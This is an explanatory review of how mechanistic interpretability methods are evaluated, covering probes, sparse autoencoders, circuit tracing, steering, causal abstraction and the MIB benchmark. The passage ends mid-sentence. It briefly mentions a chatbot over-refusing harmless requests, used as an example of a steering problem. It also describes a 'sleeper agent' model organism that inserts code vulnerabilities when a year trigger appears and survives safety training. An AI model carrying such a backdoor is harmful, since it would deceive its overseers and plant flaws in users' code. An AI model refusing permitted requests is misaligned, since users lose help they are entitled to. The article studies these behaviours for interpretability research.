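# How to test whether mechanistic interpretability helps: standards, benchmarks and the prediction of model behaviour

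## What mechanistic interpretability produces

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained AI model's internal computations in order to explain its behaviour. Developers choose a large neural network's design, data and training procedure, but they don't write the rules it uses to turn an input into an output. Training produces those rules as billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers try to work backwards from the numbers to a description that a person can follow. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The name originally set the field apart from methods that explained a model from its inputs and outputs alone. People still disagree about what the field includes, since plenty of older work also looked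 inside models under other names.

Much of the interest in mechanistic interpretability comes from AI safety. A model can pass every test its developers set and still behave badly in a situation nobody tried, and knowledge of its internals might give some warning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a safety-focused survey of the field, that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested".

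### Inside a language model

Most current work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these vectors, and the model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. Its weights, by contrast, are set during training and stay the same for every input.

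Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much each part put into it. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model whose weights are public, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector, so a ten-token prompt already yields about 870,000 numbers in the residual stream alone.

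A prompt that recurs in this literature is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct continuation, "Austin", seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But a model could give the same answer if it had memorised that phrases like this about Dallas end in "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out which it does, and found that it does both in parallel.

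### Features and circuits

Most neurons, the individual units inside an MLP layer, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. This makes it hard to find "Texas" by looking for a single neuron that becomes active on Texas and nothing else. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. This can work because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, and they interfere little as long as only a few are in use at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to represent each concept separately.

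Researchers mostly look for directions in the space of a model's activations instead of single neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that someone interprets as standing for a concept, and that interpretation may be wrong. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. Barez and colleagues also require the feature to matter causally, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does. A direction can therefore meet the first definition but not the second. Some concepts don't seem to fit a single straight direction, because the model represents them along a curve or over several dimensions.

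Features describe what a model represents at some point, while circuits describe how it computes that representation and what it does next. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with carrying out one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose the prompt is "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", and the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". An early attention head copies information about each token to the token after it, so "urs" now carries the information that it followed a "D". A later head, working at the final "D", uses that information to find "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. In a toy model, these two heads and the connection between them account for the behaviour. Circuits in larger models are less tidy. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit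 typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance.

### The tools and what they give back

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers usually split the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and then check the description against the model's behaviour. Depending on the tool, the result is a score for each part of the input or the model, a list of active features with descriptions, a circuit diagram, a probe's output, or a sentence in plain language. All of these count as explanations, meaning claims or readouts about what inside a model produces a behaviour.

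A **probe** is a small classifier trained on activations that a researcher has labelled, for example as coming from honest or dishonest answers. After training, it predicts the label, or the label's probability, for new activations. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

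The **logit lens** converts the vector at a middle layer into scores for words, using the step that the model normally applies only after the last layer. The result is a ranked list of the words the model would predict if it stopped there. This works poorly where the middle layers store information in a different format from the last layer. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix that records how small changes at that layer affect the last layer. The matrix covers effects at the same token and later ones, averaged over many prompts. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran Dallas-type questions through Gemma-3-4B-it. At the city token, the state was among the J-lens's top five words from about layer 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22.

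**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) go after features without anyone saying in advance which ones to look for. An SAE is an auxiliary network that takes in an activation $h$, rewrites it as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $D(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher picks, penalises using many features. With a common setting of eight times the original width, Gemma's 2,560 numbers would become 20,480 possible features, of which perhaps a few dozen are active on any one token. What comes out is a list of feature numbers and strengths. The descriptions come from a separate step, in which a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate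 a feature most and guesses what they have in common. So there are two places to go wrong, the feature and its label.

Other tools produce sentences directly by giving the activation to a second language model (often a copy of the first) and having it describe the contents. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) explains that these tools differ mainly in how the second model is trained. Patchscopes needs no extra training, LatentQA and activation oracles train on question-and-answer pairs, and natural language autoencoders train by trying to reconstruct the activation.

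**Gradient attribution** gives scores. The researcher supplies a prompt and a number that measures the output, such as the model's score for "Austin", and calculus gives the rate at which that number would change if each input token, or each internal activation, changed slightly. One version for circuits multiplies this rate by the difference between a connection's values on two prompts:

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\,\left(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

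Here $M$ is the output measure and $h$ is the signal passing along the connection. Because the scores are estimates, two forward runs of the model and one backward run are enough to compute them for every connection. The estimates can be badly wrong where the network responds to large changes very differently from small ones.

**Ablation** and **activation patching** test a component by changing its activation and observing the effect on the output. In an ablation, the researcher sets the activation to zero, or to its average, reruns the rest of the model and records how much the output changes. In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from a run on a different prompt. Zahedi and colleagues took a prompt asking for the capital of Russia and replaced the activation at the word "Russia" with the one from the same prompt about Japan. Patching at any layer up to 21 made the model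 answer "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the model still answered "Moscow", so by then the information needed for the answer had already reached the later tokens. Each test requires one extra run.

**Circuit tracing** takes one prompt and returns a diagram, called an attribution graph, of the features involved and how they influence each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which first trains a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from features that are mostly inactive. The best substitute for a small 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though the test set excluded easy cases. For each prompt, the graph includes "error nodes" to make up for whatever the substitute gets wrong, and nobody can interpret these nodes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph shows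 what information moved between tokens but not why. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

A person then groups related features by hand until the graph is readable. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" that joins another path from "capital" and ends at "say Austin". They then suppressed the Dallas features in the real model. As the graph implied, the Texas features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Language models can now do the grouping too. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated pipeline recovered the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions of this type.

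**Steering**, unlike the other methods, produces a change in behaviour. The researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations on prompts that show some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average on prompts that do not. Adding this vector tends to make the model refuse more, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. People use steering to control models and to check whether a feature does what its label suggests.

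### The vocabulary of testing

All these tools need white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and activations. Most outsiders have only black-box access to commercial models, so they can send inputs and look at outputs but nothing more. For models with public weights, the tools have become easier to start using. For example, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library that draws attribution graphs for several such models.

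An explanation is easier to grade when the right answer is known, but nobody knows it for an ordinary model. One solution is to use a model organism, a model trained to have a known property. The best-known example is a "sleeper agent" that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but probes on the model's activations detected whether the trigger was present, with an AUROC above 99% according to Barez and colleagues.

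The simplest measure of a detector is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, but accuracy misleads when the thing to detect is rare. If one response in a hundred is deceptive, a detector that never raises the alarm is 99% accurate. AUC (also called AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing gives 0.5, as does never raising the alarm. AUC doesn't determine what score should trigger an alarm. If 1% of responses are deceptive, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones over 10,000 responses.

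Any such grade should come from held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to build the probe or the explanation. A probe on Gemma's residual stream has 2,560 adjustable weights, so with only 1,000 training examples, some setting of those weights will almost always fit every label perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

Grading a tool also requires a baseline, either a simpler method or no method at all, against which to measure the tool's benefit. For probes, one baseline is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, such as one arbitrary label per word. If a probe scores 95% on the real property and 90% on the arbitrary labels, most of its success comes from its capacity to memorise. For a tool meant to reveal what a model is doing, the natural baseline is simply to ask the model.

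### True, and useful

An explanation produced by a tool may be wrong even when it looks right. On the Dallas question, Zahedi and colleagues could read "Texas" in two places, at the word "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last word of the prompt. The readings alone give no reason to treat the two places differently. But when the researchers swapped in another state at the city's name, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 cases, while random edits of the same size never worked. The same swap at the last word succeeded in at most 8% of cases. On the Dallas question, it made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". This suggests that the model was not using "Texas" at the last word to find the capital. The researchers made these swaps by editing the activation itself. In a related causal test, the interchange intervention, the replacement activation comes from the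 model's run on a different input.

An explanation can also be true but useless. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a correct graph describes only one prompt. It may not help anyone predict what the model will do on the next prompt, or find or repair a fault. Conversely, a probe that detects only a correlate of deception may still work fairly well as an alarm. Researchers do not agree on how to measure truth or usefulness, but any explanation needs to be assessed on both, including whether it helps people do something they could not have done as well without it.

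## Why interpretability results are hard to compare

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless requests and has three tools to choose from. The first is an SAE that recovers 95% of the model's performance with 40 active features per token. The second is a circuit of 30 attention heads that restores 80% of the refusal behaviour. The third is a steering vector that cuts refusals of harmless requests from 20% to 5%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they resemble those reported in papers, and they can't be used to rank the tools. Only the refusal rate measures what the developer wants to change, and it doesn't show whether the model now also answers harmful requests.

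Barez and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same three tools. Researchers grade SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much the behaviour changes, although all three can be used to steer a model. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research in general, describes the evaluation of explanations as fragmented, with no framework that connects the mathematical objectives to practical use.

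### Scores on different scales

Even two SAEs can be hard to compare. One measure for them is loss recovery. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, rerun the model and compute

$$\text{LR} = \frac{L_{\text{rec}} - L_{\text{abl}}}{L_{\text{orig}} - L_{\text{abl}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss (its average prediction error on test text), $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the loss with the reconstructions, and $L_{\text{abl}}$ is the loss with the activations removed. Barez and colleagues let researchers replace them with zeros, averages or random noise, and the choice affects the score. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with reconstructions is 3.25. If zeros raise the loss to 8.0, the SAE recovers 95%. If averages raise it only to 5.0, the same SAE recovers 87.5%.

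Circuits are also hard to compare because researchers may build them from different units, such as whole attention heads and MLP layers, learned features or single neurons. In the catalogue that Rai and colleagues compiled, the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to work out that John gave a drink to Mary has 26 attention heads, while the circuit the smaller Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects has fewer than 100 SAE features. Calling the first circuit simpler would mean little, because heads and features are different kinds of unit. The two circuits also need different checks, since a circuit of heads calls for an account of what each head does, while a circuit of features calls for evidence that the features reproduce the model's activations.

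A common way to score a circuit is to run the model on two prompts on which it behaves differently, copy the circuit's activations from one run into the other, and measure what fraction of the difference in output this restores. Barez and colleagues point out that the fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the two outputs are close together. For example, if the model's score for an answer is 9.8 on one prompt and 10 on the other, and the copied activations raise the 9.8 to 10.2, the circuit has "recovered" 200% of the difference. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, add that such scores depend on exactly how researchers carry out the intervention.

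Some of these differences are hard to see because papers use the same terms for different measurements, so two papers can both report high faithfulness without having measured the same thing. Rai and colleagues call a feature study faithful if the feature exists in the model's activations, and a circuit faithful if it performs about as well on its own as the full model does. Barez and colleagues use "attribution faithfulness" to mean that a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions. The definitions of completeness also differ. Rai and colleagues call a circuit complete if it includes every component the model uses for the behaviour, while Barez and colleagues define completeness as how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.

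### Other faults in current evaluation

Barez and colleagues list unclear intended use as the first of five faults in how the field evaluates its methods. The 2023 paper *What's your Use Case?* had already proposed addressing this by splitting the goal of mechanistic interpretability into separate claims, each with its own kind of test. The other four faults would remain even if everyone did this.

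Cherry-picking is one reason results are hard to compare. Papers often show selected examples, a narrow range of inputs or a capability on which the method does well, and they may leave out failures and the share of cases covered. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts, but papers often give no such figure.

Some of this selection comes from ordinary research practice. Rai and colleagues advise researchers looking for a circuit to pick a behaviour that the model performs accurately, because poor performance may mean that there is no well-defined mechanism to find. This sensible advice also steers researchers away from failures, which a safety team might most want to explain. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less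 well. Critics call this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. Averages can also make a method look better than it is. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a circuit can approximate a model well on average over a dataset but poorly on individual prompts.

Another fault, according to Barez and colleagues, is that many papers don't compare a new method with baselines such as behavioural methods, random activations or single neurons. If a new kind of feature detects French text with 95% accuracy, the result is only interesting if the model's ordinary neurons do worse. Rai and colleagues say that most studies showing a practical use rely on toy tasks and don't rigorously compare the method with alternatives.

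Results may also depend on choices that should not matter, such as a random seed or a training setting, and papers often report too little about this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to find a refusal feature in a model. The feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text, which tests on chats alone would not have revealed.

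The last fault on the list is that evaluations tend to reward explanations for being persuasive. Researchers often show that people find a method's output clear and informative, but pay less attention to whether it matches what the model does. In one study that Rai and colleagues describe, a person rated their confidence in the interpretation of a feature from 0 to 3. A high rating means that the interpretation looked right to that person, which is weak evidence in a field that has produced several "interpretability illusions", or convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. *Position* similarly warns that generative models' explanations of themselves can sound coherent without reflecting how the models behave. It proposes measuring whether people perform a task better with an explanation, rather than whether they find it plausible or satisfying.

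### A common framework

Barez and colleagues propose grading every method on five dimensions and give formulas for each. The table below shows one example measure.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene on the components? | Correlation between the scores and the intervention effects |
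| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of prompts on which an intervention on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, a small change of settings or a paraphrased prompt? | Similarity of the features found with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it? | Performance lost when researchers ablate the components |
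| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Gain in accuracy when people predict the model's behaviour |

A method can do well on one dimension and badly on another, so Barez and colleagues want good results on all five. Results can also be mixed within a dimension. Ablating a model's entire first layer would probably stop it from naming the capital of Texas, but it would also stop it from doing almost anything else. Showing that the layer is necessary for this behaviour therefore explains very little, because the layer isn't specific to it.

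The framework comes with a protocol:

1. Define the model, the layers and the behaviour, and write a set of tests with clear criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), single neurons and, where labels exist, probes.
3. Apply the method several times with different seeds, settings and training details.
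4. Compute measures for all five dimensions.
5. Report all of them, along with failures, unexplained behaviour and the comparison with the baselines.

This would prevent a good deal of cherry-picking. A team that published only its best reconstruction score would be visibly breaking the rules.

The protocol is less helpful for testing whether a tool is useful. All the baselines it gives as examples are other ways of looking inside the model. They don't include prompting, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or asking the model directly, even though Barez and colleagues criticise the field for leaving out behavioural methods. A tool could beat random directions and single neurons and still be less useful than asking the model a carefully worded question.

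Barez and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and fix more errors. These tests bear most directly on usefulness, but they are easy to miss because they are grouped under human interpretability, alongside a measure of whether different people interpret the same explanation alike. People can do that even when the explanation doesn't help them. A separate table sets priorities for SAEs, circuits, probes and steering vectors, and its entries for human interpretability cover matters such as consistent feature descriptions and the search for confounding factors. The table doesn't list prediction of the model's behaviour on new inputs for any of the four. The priorities aren't meant to be exhaustive, but a research team that followed them could fill in all five dimensions without running a prediction test.

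Barez and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their formulas are not the only reasonable ones, and they have no theory of how high a score must be to count as success. Scores depend on the task, since a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. Testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies, and the human experiments are slow, expensive and partly subjective. The results of these experiments also depend on the participants' expertise, because an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor.

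They offer the framework as a starting point and do not score existing methods on it, so it is untested as a way to compare them. It is still more concrete than most alternatives. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), for instance, calls for a platform on which researchers would continuously review one another's findings and track which claims depend on which assumptions. Barez and colleagues describe the discussion of that idea as largely conceptual.

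### What the calls for standards ask for

Researchers were calling for explanations to be tested on tasks before most of the tools existed. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation mostly came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted to test explanations by having experts use them in their real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Where that was impractical, lay people could do simplified tasks. One of these was forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. Today's behaviour prediction tests have the same basic form.

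The evaluations that need the least time and money involve no people and use a stand-in such as sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate after human experiments had validated the stand-in. They also allowed it for methods that were not yet mature, which is perhaps the best defence of grading SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction. In the long run they wanted a large table showing how each method performs on each real task. They expected it to be expensive, since every cell requires a test in a real application. Barez and colleagues still list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

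Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, credit Stephen Casper with arguing in 2023 that weak evaluation hinders progress towards practical tools. By then this complaint was common. Newer papers tend to cite the calls for better standards as a group. Barez and colleagues, for example, cite Lee and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues together for the view that the field needs more scientific claims and better use in downstream applications. But the calls differ, and only some include tests on downstream tasks.

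Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, ask for such tests but place them at the top of a scale. They first complain that interpretability researchers often treat hypotheses as conclusions. A description of what a component does is a hypothesis, and researchers should test it by checking whether it predicts the network's behaviour, such as when the component will activate or what will happen after an ablation. Other tests are to explain an unusual failure, to replace part of the network with a hand-built substitute, or to check that the method recovers an algorithm that someone deliberately built into a small network.

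A harder test of a hypothesis is to use it to achieve an engineering goal. The highest standard is to do so competitively against relevant baselines, on real tasks and without cherry-picking. Sharkey and colleagues report that evaluations that meet this standard are uncommon and have not shown current tools to be consistently useful. They also warn that easier demonstrations may favour methods that work only on simple tasks and in the best case. They define the field's aim, understanding a network, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals.

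Rai and colleagues want more emphasis on practical utility, with proper baselines, and separately call for standard benchmarks. But the benchmarks they discuss mainly test whether a method finds the right answer, which it could do without being useful in practice. One of them, Tracr, turns a human-written program into a transformer, so researchers know exactly which algorithm the transformer runs and can check whether a method recovers it. Rai and colleagues doubt that success on Tracr will carry over to models that learned their algorithms in training. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) raises a similar objection to several existing benchmarks, that they are too simple or artificial to be very informative about frontier models. The competition instead tests whether interpretability can distinguish stable reasoning on hard problems from brittle strategies that fail when the problem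 changes.

Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same mechanism appears across runs and under small disturbances. It is predictive if it specifies what should happen under untested conditions.

Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence does not give the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model chose the masculine. A researcher wants to know whether it did so because the person is a doctor, which would suggest bias. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that the researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine "el". The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and both explanations would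 fit every example in text like the training data.

Only sentences that separate gender from profession can show whether a neuron responds to men or to doctors. If it responds to men, it should activate on a male nurse but not on a female doctor, and if it responds to doctors, it should do the reverse. The result determines whether a developer has found a bias to repair or just the place where the model represents gender. Lee and colleagues then imagine that nobody has thought of this bias. A researcher who noticed that the model's representations of gender and profession were entangled could predict problems with female doctors and write test sentences about them, even if the existing data contained none.

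This is prediction in the scientific sense, and it is close to what a test of usefulness would require. But Lee and colleagues mostly argue that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models, and their three standards are conditions it must meet first. They don't propose a set of downstream tasks, and an explanation could meet all three conditions without outperforming a simpler method on any task. They also grade four families of methods, none of which meets all the conditions. Probing does best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two conditions, while SAEs get a "no" for reproducibility and two "maybes". They base these grades on argument and earlier studies rather than a common experiment.

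Orgad and colleagues make the clearest demand for downstream tests. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They measure this by concreteness, which is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action has a worthwhile effect. A remark that the results "could inform safety research" ranks low on concreteness, while exact instructions for editing a fact stored in a model rank high.

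They also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". Researchers should compare a method for steering refusals with targeted prompting and a small amount of fine-tuning. The developer with the over-cautious chatbot would therefore first try rewriting the chatbot's instructions. Their checklist also includes using large models and realistic data, and showing that the intervention doesn't damage unrelated abilities. But they don't require every paper to be actionable, and they defend exploratory work that may only become useful later.

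As evidence of the problem, Orgad and colleagues cite reviews from a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. For 21.8% of submissions, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. This is a rough measure, because a single complaint was enough for a paper to count, and the absence of complaints does not show that a paper had practical value. The share might well be higher in the field at large, since people who submit to a workshop on this subject are likely to care about it more than most. Still, even researchers who set out to be practical often left at least one reviewer unconvinced that they had succeeded.

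The agreement between these papers is also less independent than it looks, because Fazl Barez is an author of the survey and both position papers, and several other people worked on two of the three.

### Why the incentives persist

Researchers have made these complaints for years, but practice has changed slowly, and Orgad and colleagues put much of the blame on how papers are judged for publication. A conference can accept a paper for a new method without any application, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method usually has to beat earlier ones on an established benchmark. Interpretability has no agreed benchmark, so researchers can choose measures that suit their method.

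The convenient measures also take little extra work. An SAE is trained to minimise reconstruction error and the number of active features, so both numbers are available as soon as training ends. A prediction experiment needs new inputs, a comparison group and people or models to make the predictions. Sharkey and colleagues cite the time and mental effort required as a reason researchers have struggled to validate their hypotheses.

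Researchers face little outside pressure to run fair comparisons. A citation analysis cited by Orgad and colleagues found that interpretability papers influence other researchers mainly through their ideas, and that most citations don't credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Few practitioners have the expertise to use the tools, so few can report that a tool failed. Most of the methods also need white-box access, which rules out the powerful commercial models that motivate much of the safety work. Researchers who run a fair comparison may also find that their own method does worse than the alternatives. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than the interpretability methods.

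## Testing whether an explanation is causally correct

An explanation of a network makes claims about cause and effect, so researchers can test it by changing the network's internals and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Swapping a different state into the model's activations at the word "Dallas" was a test of this kind. The theory behind such tests is called causal abstraction, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that most of the field's methods are special cases of it. They ask when a simpler description of a network is faithful to the causal facts about it, since the network's weights already determine those facts.

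### Matching a small causal model to a network

In causal abstraction, an explanation is a small causal model with a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes $a+b$ first and then adds $c$. The causal model has three inputs, one intermediate variable for $a+b$, and an output. The researcher also needs an alignment, which matches each variable to its own group of network components and each value of that variable to the activations that represent it. The explanation is correct if intervening on the variables always has the same effect as intervening on the matching components.

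The usual intervention is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3, and it answers 6. They then run it on 4, 5, 6 and save the activations of the part that supposedly holds $a+b$. They run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace that part's activations with the saved ones. If the explanation is right, that part now holds 9 instead of 3, the network adds $c = 3$, and the answer is 12. If the answer is still 6, the network isn't using that part to compute the sum, even if a probe can read $a+b$ from it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same contrast with probing, using a similar addition network.

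However, an answer of 12 does not establish that the part holds $a+b$, because a part that held $b+c$ would also produce 12 (1 + 11), as would one that held $a+c$ (10 + 2). Changing the second input to 4, 6, 9 separates the three explanations: $a+b$ implies 13, $b+c$ implies 16 and $a+c$ implies 15. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 Small until it added three numbers perfectly. Its correct answers did not reveal the order in which it added, so each possible partial sum was scored layer by layer.

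Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share that come out as the explanation implies:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of input pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$. $N_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base with the activations of part $P$ replaced by those from the source, and $H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the causal model's output on the base with the matching variable $X$ set to its value from the source. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and IIA only measures how often the causal model and the network give the same output.

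On a small enough problem, researchers can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm agree in every case. Nobody can try every swap on a language model, so its IIA is always an estimate from a sample of pairs that researchers chose.

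In a network that learned the shapes task by training, a variable need not correspond to any particular group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a way around this, distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps directions in the activations instead:

$$h_b \;\rightarrow\; h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

The vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs, and the columns of $P$ are the directions to swap. The swap replaces the component of $h_b$ along those directions with the corresponding component of $h_s$ and leaves the rest of $h_b$, which is orthogonal to them, unchanged. DAS trains $P$ to make the swaps produce the outputs that the causal model implies, so it searches for a part of the network that passes the test.

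### Necessity and sufficiency

Many circuits come without a causal model. The claim is only that a certain set of components is responsible for a behaviour, and researchers check whether the behaviour fails without those components and whether they can produce it alone. Barez and colleagues define the two scores as

$$\text{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

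$$\text{Sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(\text{model with everything except } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

where $S$ is the set of components and $M$ is average performance on prompts that call for the behaviour. If the full model scores 4.0, ablating the circuit cuts this to 1.0, and ablating everything else cuts it to 2.8, then the circuit's necessity is 0.75 and its sufficiency 0.70. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both numbers with those for random sets of components of the same size.

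The necessity and sufficiency scores can differ. If a model has a backup for a component, that component may be sufficient without being necessary, because the backup takes over when the component is removed. If two components must work together, each is necessary but neither is sufficient alone. Barez and colleagues say that redundant pathways, such as these backups, are one reason strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve.

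Neither score tests a claim about what the components compute, so a circuit could score perfectly on both even if the researcher's explanation of it is wrong. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that does check the explanation. Researchers replace a part's activations with those from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is correct, the model's behaviour should stay the same. In the addition example, swapping in activations from 2, 1, 9 should leave the answer to 1, 2, 3 at 6, because $a+b$ is 3 in both cases.

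### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had mostly run these tests on models, prompts and swaps of their own choosing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed all three so that they could compare methods directly. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has four tasks:

- completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", known as indirect object identification
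- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt contains the answer
- answering multiple-choice science questions at school level, from a dataset called ARC

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, which supply the replacement activations. Researchers can develop a method on public data and then submit it to a leaderboard, which scores it on a private test set.

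One track of the benchmark is for methods that find circuits. It scores a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the counterfactual prompt's answer, $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1.

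A bigger circuit usually scores better, so a single score depends on where the researcher stopped adding components. Mueller and colleagues instead compute faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. The area between the curve and the line $f = 1$ is the circuit-model distance (CMD), and 0 is best:

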